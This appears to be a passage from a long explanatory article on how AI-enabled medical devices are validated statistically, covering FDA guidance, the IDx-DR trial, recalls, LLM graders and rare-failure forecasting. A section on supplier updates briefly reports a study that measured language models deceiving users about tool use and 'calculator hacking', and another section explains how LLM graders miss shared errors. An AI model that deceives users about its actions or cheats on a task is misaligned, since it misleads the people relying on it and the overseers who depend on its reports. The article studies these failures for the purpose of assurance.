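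Subgroup results are much less precise than the overall result. If 40 of the 400 cancers in the table were in women under 50, and the classifier found 36, the interval for that group would be 77% to 96%. The manufacturer could report the same 90% for younger women as for everyone else and still have little evidence that the classifier worked as well for them.

Repeatability is measured separately from accuracy. *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices* (2023) lists four basic aspects of validating a model: the quality of the training data, the quality of the validation data, accuracy, and repeatability together with reproducibility. Submitting the same file twice to a classifier with fixed weights would be pointless, because a deterministic model gives the same answer each time. A useful study would take a second image of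 the same patient, perhaps with another operator or scanner, and compare the two results, since the answer can change if the patient stands slightly differently.

The draft also covers devices after release. The FDA warns that a device's performance can change as its input changes, which it calls "data drift". Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards were still looser than they should be. She thought vendors were responsible for making sure their products continued to work well, but that this was "not always happening".

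### The trial of IDx-DR

IDx-DR is a program that checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels that can lead to blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the program recommends either a referral to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months. No doctor has to interpret the images. In April 2018 it became the first autonomous AI diagnostic system that the FDA authorised.

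The evidence came from a trial by Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. The reference standard used more information than the program had. Certified photographers took wider, stereoscopic photographs and scans of the retina, and a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded them.

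In all, 819 people had both a result from the program and a reference grade, and 198 of them had more than mild retinopathy, the condition that the program had to detect:

| Measure | Threshold set in advance | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |
| Patients whose images gave a result | | 96.1% | 94.6% to 97.3% |

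The estimates for sensitivity and specificity both exceeded their thresholds. The whole interval for specificity is above its threshold, but the interval for sensitivity extends more than three percentage points below its threshold of 85%. The trial is therefore good evidence that the program finds at least about 82% of cases, and weaker evidence that it finds at least 85%. Raising the lower limit to 85% with the same estimate would have required about 890 people with the disease instead of 198.

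The last row also affects how to interpret the sensitivity. About 33 people had a reference grade but no result from the program, usually because of poor images. If all of them had had the disease and the researchers had counted them as missed cases, the sensitivity would have fallen to about 75%. This assumption is extreme, and a clinic can refer such patients to a specialist anyway, but a manufacturer could easily improve its figures by designing its program to give no result for hard cases. Reporting the share of patients with a result makes this visible.

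What the figures mean for a clinic depends on how common the disease is. In a clinic where 10% of patients have it, the results for 1,000 patients would be:

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program refers the patient | 87 | 84 | 171 |
| Program advises a test in 12 months | 13 | 816 | 829 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

About half of the referrals would be false alarms, and 1.6% of the patients the program cleared would have the disease. Both figures would change in a clinic where the disease was more or less common, even if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

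### Average accuracy and dangerous failures

A sensitivity of 87.2% is an average over patients, whereas a success-run test of a conventional program would support a limit on how often the software fails dangerously.

Suppose the ordinary code around a retinal classifier occasionally swaps the results when two clinics upload images at the same moment. In a trial, a swap between two healthy patients would change nothing. A swap between a healthy patient and a sick one could look like one missed case and one false alarm, and researchers expect some of both. The device could meet its accuracy thresholds despite this fault.

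Even if someone had checked all 819 results for swaps and found none, this would show with 95% confidence only that the swap rate was below about 1 in 270. A busy service could see more than 270 patients in a day. The manufacturer has better ways to find such a fault, including requiring that each result stays with its patient, reviewing the code that handles uploads, and testing with many uploads at once. These process assurance methods work here because the correct behaviour is easy to specify.

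The tolerable error rates also differ greatly. A clinic may accept a program that misses 13% of cases if many of its patients would otherwise have no eye examination, but nobody would accept one that gives 13% of patients someone else's result.

Average accuracy also counts every missed case equally. Two programs could each find 87 of 100 cases, but one might miss only early disease that the next annual test would catch, while the other might miss patients about to lose their sight. A manufacturer that wants to claim its program rarely misses severe disease has to test it separately on patients with severe disease, of whom there are fewer.

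### Agreeing changes in advance

A trial result applies only to the version of the model tested, since retraining can change the model's output for any image. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that manufacturers generally have to submit a supplement to change a device with premarket approval. If every retraining required a new submission, manufacturers might leave a known weakness uncorrected because the fix would take too long.

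A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer agree on future changes with the regulator when it first applies. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that the plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a further submission for each one.

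For the mammogram classifier, a plan might contain the following (the details are invented):

| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Planned changes | Retrain the model on images from two new scanners, with the same patients, intended use and type of result |
| Methods | Test each new version on 400 cancers and 4,000 healthy women from hospitals that supplied no training images; release it only if the lower 95% limits are at least 85% for sensitivity and 88% for specificity |
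| Impact | The model could get worse on the old scanners, so report the results for each scanner separately |

The sensitivity test compares the lower limit, not the estimate, with the 85% threshold, which makes it stricter. A version that found 360 of the 400 cancers would pass, because its lower limit would be 86.7%. One that found 350 would fail with a lower limit of 83.9%, although its estimated sensitivity would be 87.5%.

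If the plan allowed each version to be up to two percentage points less sensitive than the one before, five updates could lower the classifier's sensitivity from 90% to 80% without breaking the rule. Comparing every version with the one that the FDA authorised, or with a fixed minimum, prevents this. The manufacturer also needs fresh test images from time to time, because developers who repeatedly see results on the same images will gradually tune the model to them.

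Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that some modifications still require a new submission even when a device has a plan. In the invented plan above, using the classifier on men or on ultrasound images would fall outside the agreed changes. The FDA guidance applies to all the main routes to market and also covers labelling and the quality system.

These plans are an example of how the FDA combines the two kinds of evidence. The plan is a process document, and a version of the model can go to hospitals only after it passes a statistical test with criteria the manufacturer set beforehand.

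### Recalls and missing studies

Public records show that many manufacturers have provided much less evidence than Abràmoff and his colleagues did. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and colleagues, *JAMA Health Forum*, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 with the agency's recall records. Sixty of the devices, about 6%, had been recalled, 182 times in total. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error, and about 43% of the recalls happened within a year of authorisation.

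Most of the recalled devices had no clinical validation. The researchers suggested that the 510(k) route might contribute to this, because it does not always require tests on patients. A manufacturer using that route must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The 2025 draft confirms that an AI-enabled device can be equivalent to a device without AI if it raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness and meets the other requirements.

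The study does not show that validation would have prevented the recalls. Companies choose which devices to validate, and those devices may differ from the rest in other ways. A recall of an AI-enabled device may also result from a faulty cable or a programming error outside the model. Devices without recalls are not necessarily accurate, since a classifier that misses slightly too many tumours may go unnoticed.

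Many authorised AI devices have no published clinical validation. In *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (2024), Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues looked for published clinical validation of 521 authorised devices and found none for 226 (43%). Only 22 had been tested in a randomised trial. Accuracy can sometimes be measured without a randomised trial, as it was for IDx-DR, but a randomised trial is the best way to find out whether patients do better when doctors use the device.

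Even less information is available on subgroups. A scoping review described in Xtalks' *What the FDA's Draft Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices Means* found that only 3.6% of approvals reported the race or ethnicity of the patients in the tests. The FDA may have received more information than it published, so the reviews of public documents probably underestimate the evidence the agency had. But hospitals have only the public documents, and cannot tell from most of them whether a device works for their own patients.

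### Devices with generative AI

Generative AI, which produces new content such as text or images, is harder to fit into this system. A classifier for one disease can be assessed by its sensitivity and specificity, but a program that drafts radiology reports can make several kinds of error in the same report, such as omitting a fracture, reporting one that isn't there or putting one on the wrong side.

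ISO/TS 24971-2:2026, ISO's guidance on risk management for machine learning, does not address this problem because it excludes generative AI. Its approach to other learned models resembles the FDA's. The final draft (ISO, 2025) calls for separate training and test data, and for acceptance criteria that the manufacturer sets at the start of development.

By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none with generative AI, a spokesperson told MedTech Dive. The agency had given a few generative products, including tools that draft reports on chest X-rays, "breakthrough" status, which does not authorise their sale. It had also admitted some to a pilot called TEMPO, in which companies are exempt from premarket authorisation while they collect data from actual use. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice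 agent.

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed generative AI in November 2024 and again in November 2025, when the topic was mental health. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance From the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI*, experts wanted the agency to distinguish products people buy for themselves from prescription devices with clinical oversight, and to draw a clearer line between medical devices and wellness products. They were also concerned about people who turned to unregulated chatbots for support. Device validation rules don't protect those people if the chatbot is not legally a device.

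On 18 August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to FDA's introductory page of the same title, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set expectations for evidence. However, the paper gives a good idea of the options the agency is considering.

The paper suggests judging risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares these factors with the probability and severity of harm in the ISO risk standard. The comparison works only in part, because independence mainly affects whether anybody notices an error. The scheme does not estimate how often the output is wrong, so it resembles the safety classes of IEC 62304, which also assume that the failure occurs.

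Evidence about errors would come from what the FDA calls a competency-based assessment, modelled on how doctors qualify. The manufacturer would first test the finished device's clinical knowledge, analysis, communication and safety on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or cases. Clinical confirmation would follow, and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options ranging from running past patients' data through the device to a prospective study. One is "shadow deployment", in which the device works alongside staff on live cases but nobody acts on its output.

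Shadow deployment comes close to statistical testing as the term is used for conventional software, because the cases arrive in the proportions found in practice. The questions in a benchmark may come in different proportions. If half of them are about rare emergencies, a score of 95% does not mean that 95% of a clinic's questions would get a good answer.

Lenz considers benchmarking and clinical confirmation essentially verification and validation under new names. She sees a more basic gap in the paper, which does not explain how a manufacturer should write the requirements that the acceptance criteria are supposed to come from. Sample sizes are also undecided, and the FDA asked for advice on them.

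The agency also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the manufacturer monitored it closely afterwards, for example by repeating the benchmarks or having clinicians review a sample of outputs. Lenz says FDA guidance already allows a similar trade-off, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to make it. Reviewing samples would also reveal rare problems slowly. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a dangerous answer, clinicians who review 500 conversations a month have only a 39% chance of seeing one in a given month.

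Many generative devices will run on a model from another company, which may update it at any time. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA would hold the device manufacturer responsible for evaluating the finished product. The model's developer could file confidential information with the FDA for manufacturers to refer to in their submissions. In 1999, the agency offered much the same arrangement to suppliers of off-the-shelf software, who could file details of their development methods, validation and known bugs. Such a file would help reviewers understand how the developer built the model, but the manufacturer would still have to measure its own device's performance.

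The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with widely varied advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In August, Covington thought formal policy might be months or years away. The FDA's October list of priorities includes drafting guidance on generative AI within 12 months, although a draft would still need public comment.

Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, is also working on rules better suited to generative AI. Its officials discussed them with American counterparts at a Boston conference in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. Atmaca and colleagues found that the European Union's device regulation is still based on the assumption that products stay the same after certification. A manufacturer whose device depends on another company's model may be unable to promise that its device will stay the same.

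## What statistical testing can and cannot show for AI-enabled devices

No one can tell from the development records of a learned component how often it will be wrong, so its manufacturer depends more on test results than the maker of a conventional program does. If a device handles 2,995 randomly drawn cases without a failure, the manufacturer can claim with 95% confidence that its failure probability is no more than 1 in 1,000. At that limit, a device that hospitals use a million times a year could still fail about 1,000 times a year.

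Large clinical trials have the same problem. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomised trial at 16 clinics in Kenya in 2025, in which clinical officers worked with or without help from a language model. Reviewers judged no serious adverse event to be related to the model. The group with the model had about 4,700 patients, so the zero-failure formula gives an upper limit of about 1 such event in 1,570 patients. This limit is optimistic because only 52 officers treated those patients, and outcomes for patients who share an officer are not independent. The paper calls the assistance safe, which is fair for common harms, but the trial was too small to rule out rare ones.

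A confidence level also accounts only for chance in drawing the test cases. If the cases come from the wrong population, or someone marks the answers incorrectly, a larger test makes the result more precise but does not correct the error.

### Different patients and hospitals

*Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues, 2025) combined 45 studies of programs that detect bleeding in brain scans. The share of bleeds that commercial systems detected was 7 to 8 percentage points lower in clinical use than in benchmark tests. For epidural bleeds, which lie between the skull and the brain's outer membrane, it was about 13 points lower.

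A change in the patient population can alter a model's rate of one kind of error but not the other. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* describes a fracture model that researchers tested again on older trauma patients. Its sensitivity hardly changed (85%, then 86%), but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. Among 1,000 patients without a fracture, that means 300 false alarms instead of 60. No reasonable confidence interval around the first specificity figure would have included the second. Another model, trained on data from several hospitals, lost only about one point of accuracy at new hospitals, so varied training data seems to help.

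Software also leaves more cases unprocessed in real hospitals than in trials. IDx-DR gave no result for 3.9% of patients in its trial. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* reports that the software could not analyse 7.8% of patients in an actual screening programme, because images were missing.

Published accuracy figures may leave such cases out. *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Pulmonary Embolisms via CT* reports that a hospital's software found 84.6% of blood clots in the lungs, but this figure excludes the 13 of 59 scans that the software did not analyse. If clots were equally common in those scans, the software flagged only about 66% of all clots.

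### What real users type

For a language model, the operational profile includes everything users might write, and nobody knows the distribution of those inputs before release. To measure how much this can matter, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios to assess at home, with help from either one of three language models or any source they liked. Participants succeeded if they named at least one condition on a list drawn up by doctors.

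| Stage | Share with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model reads the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model discusses it with a participant | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
| Participant gives a final answer | Less than 34.5% |

People without a model did better than those with one. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 participants initially left out important information. Two others described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

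Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. A model's scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using it. When a language model played the patient in place of the participants, it did better than real people, and its results correlated only weakly with theirs. The three models tested (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, but a manufacturer would still have to show this with real users.

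Users also change as they get to know a tool. Suppose a model recommends a wrong dose once in 1,000 times and nurses at first catch nine in ten of these errors, so that one in 10,000 recommendations harms a patient. After a year of good advice, the nurses check less carefully and catch only half, so the rate of harm rises to one in 2,000. The model is the same and would score the same if the manufacturer repeated its original test. Users may also try a successful tool on new tasks, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

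### Leaked test cases

A test overestimates a model's accuracy if some of the test cases were also in the training data. *Artificial Intelligence and Bioengineering Approaches for Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction* explains how this can happen even when no file is duplicated. Laboratories often have several bacterial samples from the same patient, so if developers divide the samples at random, nearly identical ones can end up in both the training data and the test data. Keeping each patient's samples together solves most of the problem, but closely related bacteria from different patients can still cause it.

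Suppose 600 of 3,000 test cases leaked into the training data and the model answers them from memory. Only the other 2,400 show how the model performs on new patients, so a test without failures supports an upper limit on the failure rate of 1 in 800 instead of 1 in 1,000. A manufacturer that builds on another company's language model usually cannot search the training data for its test cases, but it can reduce the risk of leaks by writing new cases and keeping them private.

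### Updates by a supplier

A device maker's test results could go out of date as soon as a supplier replaces the language model the device uses. A study from outside medicine, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's models, such as deceiving users about the use of tools. When GPT-5.4 replaced the previous model, the rates of 11 of the 20 kinds changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

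The team also tried to predict the new rates before release. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed its last reply and had the new model write a replacement. An AI grader then counted the misbehaviour. A device maker could do the same with past hospital requests if its supplier announced updates in advance and kept the old version running in the meantime.

Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the rates observed after release. The worst prediction was for calculator hacking, a form of cheating, which the team predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies and then found in 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, including its tools, and think better engineering could reduce them. For now, a manufacturer that predicted one failure in 1,000 this way should probably plan for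 one in 200.

Misbehaviour rates often varied more while a single model was in use than they changed when the next model arrived. This may be partly because users asked for different things over time, but OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during those periods.

### Errors by the grader

Having doctors read thousands of answers is expensive, so developers often use another language model as the grader that decides whether each output is a failure. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, give the relation between the true failure probability p and the share of outputs that the grader flags:

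share flagged = f + (s − f) × p,

where s is the share of failures that the grader catches and f is the share of correct outputs that it flags by mistake.

Suppose a grader catches 80% of failures and flags nothing in 3,000 independent trials. This result supports an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000 on the rate at which the grader flags trials. If p is the true failure probability, that rate is at least 0.8 × p, so p could be as high as about 1 in 800.

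| Failures the grader catches | Limit after 3,000 trials with none detected | Trials needed to support 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 80% | 1 in 800 | 3,744 |
| 50% | 1 in 500 | 5,990 |
| 20% | 1 in 200 | 14,978 |

The loss at 80% is modest, but the manufacturer also has to establish that the catch rate is 80%. If doctors collect 50 known failures and the grader catches 40, the 95% interval for its catch rate is 67% to 89%. At the lower end, the limit would be about 1 in 670. Feng and colleagues' method builds this uncertainty into the pass mark, and they found that every practical method did worse than an ideal one given the grader's exact error rates. One of their main comparisons used a tolerated failure rate of 25%. If the failure rate were 1 in 1,000, a random sample of 100 doctor-checked outputs would probably contain no failures, so the manufacturer would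 have to collect or invent some, and these might be easier to spot than natural ones.

False alarms can also hide real failures. With a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 1%, the grader would flag about 30 of 3,000 outputs from a perfect model and about 32 from a model that fails once in 1,000. That difference is too small to distinguish the two models, so doctors would have to review every flagged output, which is manageable for 30. If they find no real failures among them, the limit of 1 in 800 holds again.

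### Shared blind spots

The calculation assumes that the grader catches the model's actual failures at the same rate as the known failures used to test it. The actual rate may be far lower if the grader and the model lack the same knowledge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that graders marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer, and so overrated models that were less accurate than they were. The effect was stronger for models from the grader's own company or family.

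Suppose half of a model's dosing errors come from ignoring kidney function. The grader also ignores kidney function, so it catches none of these errors and 80% of the rest. It therefore catches 40% of all errors, and 3,000 trials without a detected failure support only the claim that the model's overall error rate is at most 1 in 400. The trials set no upper limit on the rate of kidney-related errors considered alone, however many the manufacturer runs.

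Adding graders helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. Three independent graders that each catch 80% of failures would together miss fewer than 1 in 100. But *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine language models was worth only about two independent graders. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Choosing graders from different companies may not solve this, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that errors were about as correlated between companies as within one. Having doctors check a random sample of the outputs that the grader passed is a better safeguard, though they will need a large sample to find rare errors.

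### Reliability from small regions

Zhao and colleagues divide the possible inputs into small cells to learn more from a limited set of test cases. Engineers make many slightly altered versions of each known image and count how many the classifier gets wrong. The method assumes that all inputs in a cell have the same correct answer and that the collected data represent actual use.

Dong and colleagues tried the extended method on artificial data, on standard sets of digits and small photographs, and on robots. In one artificial example with 62,500 cells, the classifier got 1.8% of ordinary test cases wrong, but the method estimated an error rate of 0.49%, with an almost identical upper limit. The narrow range depends on the method's assumptions. Most cells may contain no labelled example, and for those the method assumes the classifier's majority answer is correct. A region where the classifier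 is consistently wrong would therefore look nearly perfect. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is strong, and suggest paying people to label more examples.

The space of possible photographs has far too many cells to test them all, so the researchers compressed each image to 8 or 16 numbers, estimated the operational profile from these, and tested a sample of regions. They say the unsolved difficulties still include learning the profile from sparse data and determining the correct answers.

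*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) adapts the operational profile to language models. Its method groups tasks into domains and subdomains, weights each by its share of use and calculates the chance of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure. It assumes that tasks are independent and that each starts in a new session, so it could suit a tool that answers single questions about drugs, but not a therapy chatbot that remembers earlier conversations.

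### Cautious use of earlier evidence

The earlier Bayesian example started from exact beliefs about how often a program fails, which few people could justify for a learned component. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, then uses the most pessimistic set of beliefs that fits that statement. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), Salako and Muhammad derived formulas for the resulting worst-case chance that software will handle a given number of further demands.

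Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a model fails on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands, and claims nothing more. Before any testing, the worst-case chance that the model handles another 1,000 demands without a failure is 81.4%, since the remaining 10% of probability could all fall on a model that always fails. After 3,000 demands without a failure, the chance rises to 89.5%. Further failure-free testing could not raise it above 90.5%, because the worst case assigns no probability to a failure rate below 1 in 10,000.

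The answer therefore depends heavily on the assessor's starting belief, and a learned component offers less evidence for one than a conventional program does. Without a starting belief, the worst-case chance is zero. Salako and Muhammad also warn that beliefs that are cautious for one claim may not be cautious for another, and that small departures from independence between demands can change the result considerably. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) addresses the second problem by dropping the assumption of independence.

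### Forecasting from near misses

A language model that samples its words may have a small chance of giving a dangerous answer to a prompt even if it has not yet done so. Jones and colleagues estimate this chance for each test prompt, either by running the prompt many times or by using the probabilities the model calculates for its words. They then extrapolate the trend among the riskiest prompts to a larger number of users.

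Suppose a manufacturer tests 1,000 prescriptions for the chance that a model writes milligrams instead of micrograms. The riskiest one in 100 has a chance of at least 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest one in 1,000 a chance of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the method assumes that it will shrink by another third with every tenfold increase:

| Prescriptions | Chance of the wrong unit for the riskiest one | Source |
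|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The actual method fits the trend to the ten riskiest prompts. Jones and colleagues tested it on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across all their settings for this kind of forecast, they came that close 72% of the time, and the forecast was too low 34% of the time. These results are impressive for failures that had not yet happened, but a factor of ten is a large error if the manufacturer has to show a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. The method also requires the prompts in use to come from the same distribution as those in the test.

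A later test was less favourable. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. They explain that the trend may not stay straight, and that the test may lack a rare kind of prompt that appears among many users. A prescription for a premature baby with kidney failure could be such a prompt. They suggest training models so that their failures follow the trend. This greatly reduced forecast errors in their experiments, but a manufacturer would have to retest the model after the training.

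Other methods deliberately make rare failures more frequent, then correct the estimate to account for this. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, pause the model at intervals while it writes many answers to one prompt. They copy the unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards a failure, drop some of the others, and reweight the answers so that the estimate is right on average. This can take much less computing than ordinary sampling, which needs about a million runs to estimate a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure. However, the estimate applies only to that prompt, and another model is usually used to classify answers as failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) combines estimates for many prompts to predict the risk from new ones, which again requires the new prompts to resemble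 the old.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared methods for estimating probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Some methods often returned zero because they found no failures, and another tended to overestimate. The tests measured the chance of a particular next word in very small models, of one to four layers, so the task was very different from giving medical advice. These methods are more useful for finding dangerous prompts to investigate than for supporting an estimate in a regulatory submission.

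### A dose limit outside the model

A manufacturer can avoid some of these difficulties by relying less on the model. For example, a model might read a patient's notes and recommend a dose of a strong painkiller. A short conventional program would then reject any dose above 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of the patient's weight.

The manufacturer can now divide its safety claim in two. The first part, that no patient receives more than the dose limit, depends mainly on the conventional program, which the manufacturer can assure in the same way as the pump's rate check. The second, that the dose is right for the patient, still depends on the model and on statistical tests. Dong and colleagues also use conventional methods for the parts of a system that do not learn, and they use a fault tree to work out how reliable the learned part has to be.

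Suppose the manufacturer accepts that a dose above the limit may reach a patient once in a million recommendations, and a check on the model's output stops all but 1 in 1,000 of these doses. The model itself may then exceed the limit in up to 1 in 1,000 recommendations. Supporting that rate with 95% confidence takes 2,995 random cases in which the model never exceeds the limit. Without the check, it would take about 3 million.

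The program has to check the dose that the nurse will actually see. If it checks a number in a data field while the model's text contains another dose, it protects nobody. Even a perfect check misses many errors, as these invented cases for a 70-kilogram adult show:

| Situation | Right dose (mg) | Model's dose (mg) | Dose limit (mg) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced decimal point | 5.0 | 50.0 | 7.0 | Refused |
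| Kidney failure overlooked | 2.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 | Allowed |
| Dose far too low | 5.0 | 0.5 | 7.0 | Allowed |
| Allergy overlooked | None | 5.0 | 7.0 | Allowed |
| Weight entered in pounds | 5.0 | 11.0 | 15.4 | Allowed |
| Patient used to the drug | 9.0 | 9.0 | 7.0 | Refused |

A weight entered in pounds causes both the model and the check to fail. If this error caused 1 in 100 of the model's excessive doses, the check would stop only 99% of them. The model would then have to suggest an excessive dose no more than once in 10,000 recommendations, and testing that would require 29,956 cases.

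A strict limit can make the program refuse correct doses, as the last row shows, and if this happens often, staff will look for ways around it. A higher limit would allow more overdoses. The manufacturer could add rules for kidney function and allergies. Each rule would shift a little more of the safety claim to conventional software, but some decisions would still depend on the model.

### Monitoring after release

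Use by real patients shows some things that a test cannot, because the patients and prompts come from the actual operational profile, but only if someone examines the results. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI after introducing it in 2024. Most of those hospitals did not check continuously for changes in performance.

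Monitoring also depends on staff noticing failures, just as a test depends on its grader. If a hospital network uses the dose model a million times and receives no reports of wrong doses, the upper limit on the model's error rate is about 1 in 330,000 if staff report every failure, 1 in 33,000 if they report one in ten and 1 in 3,300 if they report one in 100. Nobody knows the reporting rate without a separate check, and it probably differs by type of error. A nurse is likely to question a tenfold overdose, but if a dose is too low and the patient stays in pain, the nurse may think the patient needs more.

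The conventional check can supply part of the missing information by recording every dose it refuses. If the model makes 1,000 recommendations a day and the check normally refuses one, five or more refusals in a day would occur by chance only about once in nine months. A sudden run of such days could alert the manufacturer to a supplier's update before any patient was harmed. But the record does not include wrong doses below the limit.

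To find those, doctors have to review a random sample of recommendations, including ones that nobody complained about. Such audits need to be large. The hospital that used software to find blood clots in the lungs audited it twice, and the software's sensitivity appeared to rise from 84.6% to 90.9%. The hospital's paper suggests that the software may have adapted to feedback, but each audit covered only a few dozen scans, so the difference could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85%, each audit would need about 690 patients with clots. A hospital that sees ten such patients a month would need almost six years to collect that many, and by then the supplier would probably have replaced the software several times.
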